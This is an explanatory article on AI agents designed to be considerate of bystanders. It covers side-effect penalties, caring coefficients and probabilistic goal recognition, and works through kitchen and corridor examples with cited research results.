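# Goal and plan recognition errors in agents that try to be considerate of others

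## What is a considerate agent, and why does it have to guess what others want?

A considerate agent is a robot or computer program whose objective includes both its own task and what its actions leave other people able to do. Examples are a delivery robot that parks out of everybody's way and a cooking robot that leaves some milk in the fridge. The idea comes from AI safety research and starts from an old problem with instructions. People who write an objective for a machine describe what they want done but omit nearly everything they want left alone.

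### Side effects

The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward and going around takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption beforehand. The robot treats anything left out of its objective as having no value, so it will do a lot of damage for a tiny gain on its task.

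*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defines a side effect as any change a plan makes to the world that is not part of its goal. The broken vase is one example. Another is a screwdriver that a household robot still has when its plan ends, which may be convenient for the robot but will annoy anyone else who needs a screwdriver. In this account, the people affected by a change determine whether it is good or bad.

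Klassen and colleagues regard changing as little as possible as a reasonable fallback for an agent that knows nothing about anyone. But Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that if the designer simply penalises any difference between the room now and the room at the start, a robot has a reason to undo what other people do, and to put back every chair they move. They argued that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding harm to others' interests: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." To avoid that harm, an agent needs some picture of what those interests are, and in 2016 Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were a long way from having one.

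### An agent that shares a kitchen

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2022) proposes that an agent should weigh the future wellbeing and agency of others around it, where agency means roughly their power to get things done. It gives the example of a kitchen shared by university students, where the agent cooks and leaves, and then someone else comes in to cook. If the agent left the fridge open, the food has spoiled. If it put the salt on the top shelf, a short student has to struggle to reach it. The agent cannot give the students orders or pay them to cooperate, and they will keep doing whatever they usually do, so the agent has to do all the adjusting. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) describes a robot chef in a dormitory kitchen, which should clean up after itself, leave milk if others may need it and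 keep allergens away from students with severe allergies.

The 2022 paper makes this precise with value functions. A value function assigns each state of the world the total reward that a particular person can expect to collect from that state onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a student who means to bake, a kitchen with eggs has a high value and a kitchen without them has a low one. The agent does not know the next student's value function, so it holds a set of candidates with a probability for each. It earns extra reward for finishing in a state that has a high value under these candidates. The paper calls the weights on the agent's own reward and on this extra reward caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else if the weight on others is zero, and goes to more trouble for them as that weight rises.

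It is often easier to talk about options than about values. An option here is something that a person could still do from the present state, such as bake a cake or leave by the back door. (Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, has a narrower technical meaning for the word: a packaged skill with its own start states, policy and stopping rule.)

### Why it cannot protect everything

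Closing the fridge helps whoever comes next, and an agent can do it without knowing anything about them. It has to guess what others want when it can keep one option open only by closing another, or only by doing its own work worse than its designers would accept.

Klassen and colleagues built a toy case of this. A robot truck has to cross a grid to a factory, and it leaves oil on every cell it touches, which keeps animals from entering those cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts the animals off from all three. The truck can also clean up its oil, but only on three cells. In the better plan, the beaver can still get to the tree and the raccoon to the fountain, but the wood stays out of reach. The lost wood is a goal side effect, meaning a goal that somebody could reach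 before the agent acted but not afterwards. Whether the wood was the right thing to give up depends on what the beaver wanted, so Klassen and colleagues suggest weighting each goal by the probability that somebody will pursue it.

In one experiment in *Be Considerate*, an agent must put a key back in one of three places, and it has to go farther to serve more people. The nearest place serves 40% of the people who might need the key, the next serves 80%, and only the farthest serves them all.

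An agent's bystanders are people who share a space with it but whom it does not work for. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms, leaving the rest of the team struggling to meet. They note that space and resources are finite, and that the assistant often doesn't know what the bystanders are trying to do. They generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to benefit the user, with nothing in its objective about the bystander. They then measured how much the bystander's moves influenced what happened over the next three steps, compared with the same scene under an assistant that acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending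 on the assistant's abilities and how it learned to help. The grids are tiny and the bystander is a simple route planner, so these percentages should not be read as estimates for a real office.

### Goals, plans and probabilities

An agent with such a term needs probabilities for what people want, and the obvious evidence is what they are doing. Researchers call this kind of inference plan recognition. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2018), describes it as working out an agent's goals and plans from its observed actions. A goal is the result someone wants, and a plan is the sequence of steps they intend to take to get it. A student's goal may be a plate of pasta, and the plan may start with filling a pot. Several plans can serve one goal, and one action can belong to plans for different goals.

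Guessing only the goal is called goal recognition, and it is often enough for a considerate agent. It is not enough in the wildlife example. After the truck cleans its three cells, the raccoon can still reach its goal, the fountain, but not by the route it had planned.

The student who fills a pot is not trying to tell the robot anything. This is the keyhole setting, which *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes as one where the people under observation either do not know that someone is watching or do not care. Albrecht and Stone found that the vast majority of methods assume this setting. Some work goes further and assumes that the observer has no effect on the person it watches. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) illustrates this with a high-altitude drone monitoring targets on the ground. The assumption fits a drone better than a kitchen robot, because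 people see the robot, step around it, and may change their plans because of where it is standing.

The recognition problem itself has a fairly standard form, which *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) states in a few lines. The recogniser has a model of the available actions and the starting situation, a list of possible goals, the actions it has seen so far, and a probability for each goal before it saw anything. Its answer is a new probability for each goal on the list. The list is the hypothesis set. The probability of a goal before any observation is its prior. The likelihood is the probability that somebody with that goal would act as the person did, and the posterior is the probability of the goal once the recogniser has taken the action into account. Bayes' rule ties them together, with $g$ for a goal and $o$ for the observed actions:

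$$P(g \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(o \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Suppose a student walks into the shared kitchen, where on past evenings 70% of students came to cook pasta and 30% came to make tea. This student fills the kettle. Suppose 90% of tea makers do that, and 20% of pasta cooks do too because a kettle boils water faster than the hob.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
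|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 0.34 |
| Tea | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66 |

The robot can cook rice, which ties up the only pot, or porridge, which uses up the last of the milk. Suppose blocking the pasta is as bad as leaving the tea without milk. Before the student touches the kettle, the robot should choose porridge to spare the pot. Once the student has touched it, the robot should choose rice to spare the milk, though there is still about one chance in three that the student came to cook pasta and needs the pot.

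### When the probabilities are wrong

The agent in *Be Considerate* does not watch other people to work out what they want. It is given a probability distribution over value functions, and the others act only after it has finished. An earlier version, by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also covers people who act at the same time as the agent. In that case, the agent might take a tool from the shed and keep it for its whole shift, long after it last needed it, while others wait. The agent is given the probabilities in that version too.

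Someone or something has to supply the distribution over other people's value functions. The 2022 paper lists among its limitations that an inaccurate distribution may lead the agent to behave in ways that fail to accommodate others or actually harm them. It gives this risk one sentence and no dedicated experiment, and in most of its tests the agent simply knows the next person's value function. One comparison comes close to testing the risk. An agent that assumed the next cook was just like itself prepared food with peanuts and then cleaned up, which would have been enough for its own purposes. The next cook had an allergy, needed the kitchen disinfected, and could not cook at all.

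That agent failed to accommodate someone, but a considerate agent can also do active harm by acting on a wrong guess about what someone wants. In another of the experiments, the agent turns on the oven to save the next student some waiting. If the student had come for a salad, the agent would have left a hot oven that nobody was going to use, whereas an indifferent agent would not have turned it on.

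### A person, three doors and a cart

A corridor with three doors is simpler than a kitchen, which makes it easier to work out exactly how a wrong guess leads to a wrong decision. The corridor's floor is a grid, open on all sides. A person at (0,0) can move one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically, and each move adds 1 to the length of the path. Door L is at (-2,4), door M at (0,4) and door R at (2,4).

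```
 4    L   .   M   .   R
 3    .   .   .   .   .
 2    .   .   .   .   .
 1    .   .   .   .   .
 0    .   .   P   .   .
     -2  -1   0   1   2
```

The shortest path to M is four moves straight up. L and R each take six moves, four up and two sideways, which the person can make in any order.

A robot has to leave a cart somewhere while a person walks to a destination the robot doesn't know. The person is a bystander, because the robot does not work for them and cannot tell them where to go. A nearby spot may block the way to one of three doors, while a spot that would bother nobody requires a long trip. The robot therefore uses the person's first steps to estimate how likely they are to be heading for each door, and picks a spot accordingly. It can go wrong if those steps fit more than one door, if the person makes a mistake or is only exploring, if they are heading somewhere other than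 the three doors, or if the robot is more confident in its guess than the evidence supports.

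## How does a belief about goals decide which options get protected?

The robot with the cart has to use three probabilities, one for each door, to choose where to park. Two 2022 papers by overlapping groups of researchers contain rules for this kind of choice. Alamdari and colleagues add a term for other people to the reward of an agent that learns by trial and error. Klassen and colleagues work on symbolic planning, in which a program describes the world as a list of facts and searches for actions that make the desired facts true. They score a plan by how many of other people's goals and plans it spoils.

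### A reward that includes other people

Call the agent's ordinary reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ its own reward, $r_1(s,a,s')$. Alamdari and colleagues replace it with

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

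The agent has finished when it reaches a terminal state, so it receives the reward for others only once, at the end. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the two parts of the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. $\mathcal{V}$ is the list of candidate value functions, and $P$ gives the probability of each. The candidates can belong to several people or represent different things that one person might want, as in the corridor.

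$F$ boils the candidates down to one number. There are three versions of it:

| Rule | $F(\mathcal{V},P,s')$ |
|---|---|
| Expected return | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$ |
| Penalty for negative change | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$ |

Under expected return, likely goals count for more than unlikely ones, and the agent is rewarded for making other people better off as well as for not making them worse off. The penalty for negative change removes the reward for helping. It compares the state the agent leaves with the starting state $s_0$ and counts whichever has the lower value. The worst-case rule considers only the candidate who does worst, so the probabilities don't matter, except that a candidate with probability zero is excluded.

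Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doll. Six agents enter a grid one at a time from different places, and each wants to play with the doll and leave the way it came in. The first agent decides where to leave the doll, with an $\alpha_2$ of 10 and equal probabilities for all six. Under expected return, it leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority. Under the worst-case rule, it picks the spot that gives the farthest agent the shortest walk. Under the penalty for negative change, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. Without any term for others, it takes the doll with it when it leaves.

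If an agent receives a reward for finishing, it may prefer never to finish when it expects that reward to be bad. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the agent maximizes expected return without discounting, every step has a negative reward, and there is some way to finish. Never finishing would then add up to an unlimited negative reward, which is worse than any final reward.

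The formula can also give each person a separate coefficient. In another of the grids, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 whenever anybody walks through it. The acting agent goes first and agent 3 comes later. If the acting agent's coefficient for agent 2 is 0, it walks through the garden, and if the coefficient is 1, it walks around. At 10 it builds a fence, which lowers its own reward by 50 and forces agent 3 to take the long way. Damage by agent 3 weighs roughly 20 at a coefficient of 1, too little to justify the fence, but 200 at a coefficient of 10. Protecting agent 2 this way makes agent 3 worse off. In 2024 Alamdari and colleagues suggested fairer ways to combine people's rewards, such as larger coefficients for those who expect the least, but ran no new experiments.

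### What happened in the kitchen

Alamdari and colleagues tested expected return in four versions of the shared kitchen, with both coefficients set to 1 and a cost of 1 per action. They compared it with an agent that has no term for others and with a baseline modelled on earlier work by Krakovna and others. The baseline agent also takes into account what can happen in the kitchen later, but it assumes that whoever comes next has the same abilities it does. In the table, the first number is the extra steps the acting agent takes and the second is the extra steps the next cook needs, both compared with an agent that starts from the original state and considers only itself.

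| Scenario | No term for others | Assumes the next cook is like itself | Knows the next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad (close the fridge) | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut (allergic cook) | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt (short cook) | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies (preheat the oven) | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In three of the scenarios, the acting agent can save the next cook's meal by taking one or two extra steps. In the fourth, one extra step saves the next cook two. These benefits outweigh the extra effort, but they show only that the method works when the agent's belief is correct. The wrong assumption that left the allergic cook without a meal does no harm in Salad, where the two cooks do have the same abilities, or in Cookies. It makes the short cook take only one extra step to reach the salt.

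Raising the coefficient $\alpha_2$ doesn't always help either. In a larger grid modelled on Minecraft, two agents need the same key, one after the other, to get into a factory and make a box. With an $\alpha_2$ of 0, the first agent leaves without returning the key, and the second can't make anything. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, the first agent drops the key off on its way out, with little or no loss to itself. With a large $\alpha_2$, the first agent carries extra materials to the factory for the second, and the average reward of the two goes down.

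### Counting what people can still start

Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that drops value functions and uses options in the narrower sense of reinforcement learning. An option's start states form its initiation set, $\mathcal{I}$. The final payment becomes

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{\mathcal{I}} P(\mathcal{I})\cdot \mathbb{1}[s' \in \mathcal{I}]$$

where $P(\mathcal{I})$ is the probability that the next person will try that option, and the bracket is 1 if they can start it from the state the agent leaves and 0 if they can't. In other words, the agent gets $\alpha_2$ times the probability that the next person can do what they came to do.

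In the key example, the agent can leave the key in one of three places, and five other agents are equally likely to come for a package. With a coefficient of 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest place, which only two of the five can use. With a coefficient of 5, it goes on to the second place, and with 25, it makes the long trip to the third.

The numbers match the formula. Ignoring discounting, going from 40% to 80% is worth 0.4 of a step at a coefficient of 1 and two steps at a coefficient of 5. Going from 80% to 100% is worth one step at 5 and five steps at 25. The agent's belief affects its choice in the same way as the coefficient. If the agent had thought there was a 0.9 probability that the next visitor would be one of the two who can use the nearest place, then at a coefficient of 5 the second place would have been worth at most half a step more, and the agent would have left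 the key in the nearest one.

### Where to leave the cart

The corridor is a small case of the same formula. There are three places for the cart. The robot can push it up against door L or against door R, which costs 1 and stops that door from opening, or take it to a bay at the far end, which costs 4 and closes nothing. Nowhere that the robot can park blocks door M. The person's three options are to go through L, M or R, and the caring coefficient is 10. The robot's total reward is minus its cost plus 10 times the probability that the person's door still opens, so the best spot is the one that minimises

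$$\text{cost of the spot} + 10 \times P(\text{the person wants the door it closes}).$$

For a few beliefs this gives:

| Belief (L, M, R) | Against L | Against R | Far bay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4 | Far bay |
| 0.35, 0.36, 0.29 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4 | Against R |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 7 | 2 | 4 | Against R |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 10 | 1.2 | 4 | Against R |

Using the bay adds 3 to the robot's penalty compared with parking against a door, while closing a door adds 10 times that door's probability. The robot therefore uses the bay only if L and R each have a probability of at least 0.3, and it is indifferent if the less likely one is at exactly 0.3. Otherwise it parks against the less likely of the two. If M has a probability above 0.4, L and R share less than 0.6, so at least one of them is below 0.3 and the robot won't use the bay.

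The line depends on the coefficient and on how much the person loses. With a coefficient of 25, the line is at 0.12. With a coefficient of 5, it is at 0.6, which L and R can't both reach, so a robot with that coefficient never uses the bay. In the corridor, all three doors are equally important, but if L led to a first-aid room and losing it were ten times as bad, the line for L would drop to 0.03. Alamdari and colleagues list this as an unsolved difficulty, because different people's rewards may be on very different scales and it is hard to know which coefficients would correct for this.

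An error in the probabilities matters if it moves one of them across a threshold. Between the last two rows of the table, the probability of L rises from 0.60 to 0.90, but the robot does the same thing. Between the first two rows, the probability of R falls by only about 0.04, but the robot closes a door it would have left open. The point where L and R are equally likely is also a threshold, because below 0.3 the robot only compares the two.

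An error that puts the robot's belief just across a line does little harm. If L, M and R are really equally likely and the robot believes the second row, it parks against R at a true expected cost of 4.33, when the lowest available was 4. The harm is larger when the true probabilities are far on the other side of the line. Suppose the person's first steps really justify 0.1 for L, 0.3 for M and 0.6 for R, but the robot believes the last row. It parks against R at a true expected cost of 7, when parking against L would have had an expected cost of 2.

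The worst-case rule gives a different robot. As long as L has any probability above zero, parking against L counts as 1 + 10 = 11, the same as if the person were certainly going there. The same goes for R, so the robot takes the bay whether L has 0.5 or 0.001. This robot is immune to most mistakes about the size of a probability. But if L goes from 0.001 to exactly 0, the cost of parking there drops from 11 to 1 and the robot closes the door. Under expected return, the same change moves the cost by 0.01. A robot that uses the worst-case rule therefore needs a recogniser that never gives a zero to a goal that is still possible, and the strict kind of plan recognition in the next section gives out zeros all the time. (The penalty for negative change makes no difference here. The cart can only close doors, so it gives the same answers as expected return.)

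### Goals, plans and the oil on the road

Klassen and colleagues start from a list $H$ of pairs, each made up of a goal $g$ and an agent $i$ who could reach it before the acting agent did anything. The score of a plan $\pi$ is

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{(g,i)\in H} w(g,i)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ cannot reach } g \text{ after } \pi\,]$$

If every weight is 1, the score is the number of goal side effects. If $w(g,i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ acts next and has goal $g$, the plan with the lowest score is the most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable. Klassen and colleagues mention that the weights can also represent a goal's importance, which would preserve people's freedom to choose unexpected goals.

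This resembles the option-counting formula but leaves out the agent's own effort. Klassen and colleagues compare plans by their score alone, so the agent takes any detour, however long, that saves a goal with a positive weight. In the corridor, their robot would go to the far bay even if L had a probability of 0.01. Probabilities affect the choice only when every available plan blocks a goal. If the bay were full, the robot would park against the less likely door.

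The truck that leaks oil is in that position. Driving straight to the factory scores 3, and the careful route scores 1 because of the lost wood. Spoiling the raccoon's route to the fountain doesn't change the score.

To count such losses, Klassen and colleagues define a policy side effect. A policy here is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each state it covers, such as "follow this route to the fountain". A policy side effect occurs when a policy that would have reached its goal no longer does. Making a goal unreachable always causes a policy side effect, because no policy can then reach it, but a policy can also fail while its goal is still reachable another way. On the careful route, the truck makes one goal unreachable but breaks two of the animals' policies, the beaver's route to the wood and the raccoon's route to the fountain.

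A truck that guessed the raccoon's goal perfectly and protected it could still leave oil in the raccoon's path, because the raccoon could reach its goal another way. Klassen and colleagues want to spare others the effort of replanning, which is considerable for some people. A blind person who has learned one route through a building gets little help from the existence of another.

When Klassen and colleagues set their planner to minimise policy side effects instead of goal side effects, it found a route for the same problem that broke only one of the animals' plans instead of both. Closing off a goal always counts as breaking a plan, so this route closed off at most one goal. It was as good for the animals' goals as the careful route and better for their plans, but a planner that counts only goals would rate the two routes equally.

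Counting broken plans treats a small nuisance and a disaster alike. Suppose the robot leaves the cart in the open, at (0,2), where it closes no door. A person going to M has only one shortest path, straight up, and now needs six moves instead of four. A person going to L has 15 shortest paths, and 6 of them pass through (0,2). If they had planned to take one of those 6, their plan is broken, but they can step left when they see the cart and still arrive in six moves. Each case counts as one policy side effect. A value function that counted steps would show a loss of two steps for the first person and none for the second. Klassen and colleagues mention a variant of their definition that takes such losses into account, but leave it for later work.

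### How the planner finds a careful plan

Finding a plan with the lowest score is hard because the score depends on what other agents could do after the plan ends. Klassen and colleagues solve this by rewriting the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can handle it. The planner first finds a way for the acting agent to reach its own goal, and a special action then stores a copy of the resulting state. Next, for each pair of agent and goal on the list, the planner tries to reach the goal using that agent's actions. If it succeeds, it ticks the pair off at no cost. If it can't, it has to use a "cross" action, whose cost is the weight of the pair. Before each new pair, it resets the world to the stored copy. Only the cross actions have a cost, so the lowest-cost plan overall is one whose first part leaves the smallest total weight of goals out of reach.

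For policy side effects, the planner already has the other agents' plans, so it doesn't need to search for them. It works backwards from the goal of each plan to find what must be true for the last step to succeed, then the last two steps, and so on. If any of these conditions holds in the state that the acting agent leaves, the other agent can still reach its goal by carrying out the corresponding final steps of its plan.

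Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues tried this on the truck and on nine problems adapted from planning competitions. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* describes the domains, which are Zenotravel, where aircraft carry people; Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can't stand on a painted one; and Storage, where hoists move crates into depots. Each aircraft, robot or hoist is a separate agent. The table adds up the counts by domain. The first three columns of numbers show broken plans and the last three show closed goals. "Least change" is a planner that alters as few facts as possible, without regard to who needs them.

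| Domain | Plans broken: ordinary | Least change | Plan-preserving | Goals closed: ordinary | Least change | Goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife (1 problem) | 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Zenotravel (3) | 9 of 16 | 9 | 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Floortile (3) | 16 of 16 | 11 | 1 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Storage (3) | 12 of 17 | 10 | 3 | 2 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 of 52 | 33 | 11 | 6 of 27 | 4 | 1 |

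Ordinary planning broke 40 of the other agents' 52 plans but made only 6 of their 27 goals unreachable, so in these domains the agents usually had another way to get what they wanted. Planning to change as few facts as possible helped only slightly. In one Floortile problem, the planner changed two facts instead of six but made a goal unreachable that ordinary planning had left reachable. Planning around the other agents' actual plans cut the number of broken plans from 40 to 11.

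Klassen and colleagues rightly caution that it is difficult to draw conclusions from these numbers, because so much depends on the details. They also chose domains in which agents can get badly in each other's way. The careful planners took at least ten times as long, up to 97 seconds on a problem that ordinary planning solved in half a second. A bigger limitation for the question of beliefs is that the experiments set all the weights to 1, so the planner minimised the number of goals or plans it spoiled. No experiment used probabilities as weights.

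### Where the probabilities come from

Klassen and colleagues specify their planner's beliefs in advance, as Alamdari and colleagues do for their agent. The obvious next experiment is to have a goal recogniser supply the beliefs for one of these penalties and measure what bystanders lose when the recogniser makes its usual mistakes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained with a penalty for side effects and a separate reward for the welfare of others. The agent crosses a grid to a target, past large vats, and sometimes a person is trapped in one. In one layout with a trapped person, an agent with only the side-effect penalty left nearly all the vats intact and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. With both terms it rescued them 99.8% of the time, and in the same layout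 without a person it still left 99% of the vats alone. But the agent doesn't infer what the person wants. It judges the person's situation by what it has learned from its own experience, which includes getting stuck in vats. This works for a person in a vat, because nobody wants to be there, but it wouldn't let a robot work out which of three doors somebody is walking to.

The closest work to the missing experiment is *HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026), which tests a household robot. A vision language model infers a person's goal from a series of images of them at home and writes it as a list of facts, such as the second mug being in the sink. A planner adds this list to the robot's own goal and looks for a joint plan that achieves both without the person and the robot needing the same object at the same time. The robot either delivers something to where the person is going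 or puts away a misplaced item without taking what the person needs. Liu and colleagues ran 2,400 simulated trials and checked each plan against the person's true goal.

The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, guessed the person's whole goal correctly in 64% of trials. When it did, 97.9% of the plans succeeded, compared with 20.6% when it didn't. Part of that gap could come from some activities being harder in every way, so Liu and colleagues also replaced the guess with the true goal, changing nothing else. Overall success rose from 69.7% to 96.4%. The share of the person's goals that the plans achieved rose from 82.6% to 99.9%, while the share of the robot's own goals rose from 93.1% to 96.4%. Accuracy in guessing the person's goal was strongly correlated with whether the person's goal was achieved (0.78) and only weakly with whether the robot's was (0.19). A wrong guess mostly affects the person's goals,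 so a robot that checks only whether its own task succeeded will rarely detect its mistakes.

In these trials, the planner generates part of the person's behaviour by working out how they would continue. Real people would act differently, which Liu and colleagues treat as outside the scope of their work. The robot is also partly there to help, so the person is not purely a bystander. The planner treats the model's guess as a requirement, so it weighs no probabilities and gives the alternatives no protection. Suppose a cart robot built this way assigned probabilities of 0.40 to L, 0.25 to M and 0.35 to R. It would keep L open and could park against R, at an expected cost of 4.5, compared with 4 for the bay.

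## How can a planner work out what someone is trying to do?

A planner looks for actions that reach a given goal, while a plan recogniser starts with some of the actions and looks for the goal. Older recognisers compared the actions with a library of prewritten plans. For the corridor, such a library would need 31 entries just to cover the shortest routes to the three doors. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, showed how a recogniser can instead work out plans as needed, by running a planning algorithm on a model of the possible actions.

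### Which goals fit what the person did

Ramírez and Geffner assume that people never waste effort. A goal remains possible if at least one of its least-effort plans contains the observed actions in the order they happened. The observer may have missed actions in between. A plan with steps a, b, c, d and e fits somebody who did b and then d, but not somebody who did d and then b.

In a building with eleven rooms, A to K, a person starts in A and may be heading for C, I or K. An observer sees them go from A to B and, later, from F to G. At least one shortest route to I and at least one to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

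There may be too many lowest-cost plans to check one by one, so Ramírez and Geffner turn the observed actions into extra goals. For each observed action, they add a copy to the model that has the same effects and also records that the action has been done. The copy can be used only if the previous observed action has already been recorded. They then compute the lowest cost of reaching the goal, with and without the requirement that all the observed actions be recorded. If the two costs are equal, the observed actions fit a lowest-cost plan and the goal remains a candidate.

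Suppose a tower of lettered blocks reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom, and someone is rearranging the blocks to spell *year*, *yeast* or *tray*. An observer sees them lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick T up from the table. *Year* doesn't use T, and in *yeast* T is the bottom block, so it can stay on the table. In *tray* T goes on top, so the person has to pick it up again. The shortest plan for *tray* can include all three observed moves, but plans for the other two words need extra steps to include them. The recogniser therefore keeps only *tray*.

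Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on 2,447 problems from four domains. In one domain, someone walks through a network of locations towards one of about 11 destinations. Given a tenth of the actions, the recogniser narrowed these to an average of two. In the word-spelling domain, it narrowed 20 possible words to ten. The exact method took more than 20 minutes on average for the word problems. An approximate version, which ignores that actions can undo each other's effects, took about a third of a second. Its answers overlapped with the exact ones by 74% to 94%, depending on how many actions it was given.

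The method only keeps goals or removes them; it doesn't rank them. After one step up in the corridor, all three doors remain. After one step left, the method removes M and R, because no shortest route to either begins that way. The robot that uses the worst-case rule would then park against R, since R is no longer in the hypothesis set. If the person steps left and then back again, no shortest route to any door contains both moves, so the hypothesis set is empty.

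### From a filter to probabilities

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* dealt with this problem by giving each goal a probability. In its Noisy Walk example, a person crosses an 11-by-11 grid from the middle of the bottom row towards one of six destinations, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. The person reaches E by a roundabout path that isn't part of a shortest route to any destination, so the 2009 method rules out all six.

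The 2010 method does not rule out any of them. A, B and C have the highest probabilities up to step 3, C and D after step 7, and E, the correct destination, is alone at the top after step 11. A robot that had to decide after three steps which destination to keep open would have had little reason to pick E.

The probabilities come from comparing two costs for each goal $G$. One is $c(G,O)$, the cheapest cost of reaching $G$ with a plan that contains the observed actions $O$. The other is $c(G,\overline{O})$, the cheapest cost of reaching it with a plan that doesn't. Their gap is the cost difference:

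$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\overline{O})$$

To get both costs, Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the planning problem for each observed action. An observed action makes its fact true only if the previous action's fact is already true, so the last fact becomes true only when a plan includes all the observed actions in order. They ask a planner for the lowest-cost plan that reaches $G$ with the last fact true, and then for the lowest-cost plan that reaches $G$ with it false. Any standard planner can do this without modification, and ten candidate goals take 20 calls.

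They then assume that a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by the rationality parameter $\beta$. Weighing the best plan that contains the observed actions against the best plan that doesn't gives the likelihood:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(G,O)}}{e^{-\beta c(G,O)} + e^{-\beta c(G,\overline{O})}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta \Delta(G,O)}}$$

Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods and priors into a posterior for each goal. If the person could have reached the goal just as easily with or without the observed actions, the difference is 0 and the likelihood is one half. If avoiding them would have meant a detour, the difference is negative and the likelihood is above one half. The likelihood reaches 1 if the goal can't be reached without them.

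After six steps of Noisy Walk, the lowest-cost path to A that includes those steps costs about 11.2, and the lowest-cost path that doesn't costs about 8.1. The cost difference is about 3.2 for A and about 0.8 for C. With a $\beta$ of 1, the likelihoods would be about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so at equal priors C would be more than seven times as probable as A.

### One step up in the corridor

Ramírez and Geffner also describe, without working out the numbers, the case on which the corridor is modelled, with a person whose first move is one step up. With equal priors and a $\beta$ of 1, the calculation goes like this:

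| Door | Cheapest with the step up | Cheapest without it | Cost difference | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| M | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The step up is on a shortest route to every door, but it is still evidence for M. Somebody going to L could just as well have started by going left, and somebody going to R by going right. Starting sideways would have taken somebody going to M six moves instead of four, because they would have had to step back again. A person going to M was therefore more likely to step up, so the probability of M rises and those of L and R fall. L and R are now both below 0.3, so the robot won't take its cart to the far bay.

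Suppose the person was going to L and chose to go up first. The recogniser's best guess is M, although the person has done nothing odd and the recogniser's arithmetic is correct. Ramírez and Geffner regard this as entirely reasonable, and it is if the aim is to bet on one destination. A robot that wants to keep L open also has to consider the 0.27 probability of L.

### What beta does

The rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how much cost differences affect the likelihoods. At 0, every likelihood is one half and the posterior equals the prior, whatever the person does. In the corridor, after one step up, the probability of M is 0.42 with a $\beta$ of 0.5, 0.47 with a $\beta$ of 1 and just under 0.50 with a $\beta$ of 2. It never goes above one half, because L and R keep a likelihood of one half however large $\beta$ is.

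A step left is on a shortest route to L but adds two moves for anyone going to M or R. The cost differences for M and R are therefore positive, so raising $\beta$ pushes their likelihoods towards 0. With a very high $\beta$, the recogniser in practice rules out the same goals as the 2009 method. If $\beta$ is too high for the person being observed, the recogniser will be overconfident.

A value of $\beta$ is meaningful only if we know what unit the robot counts in. If it counts seconds instead of cells and each cell takes two seconds, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives the same probabilities as a $\beta$ of 1 did with cells.

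### Plans that the formula leaves out

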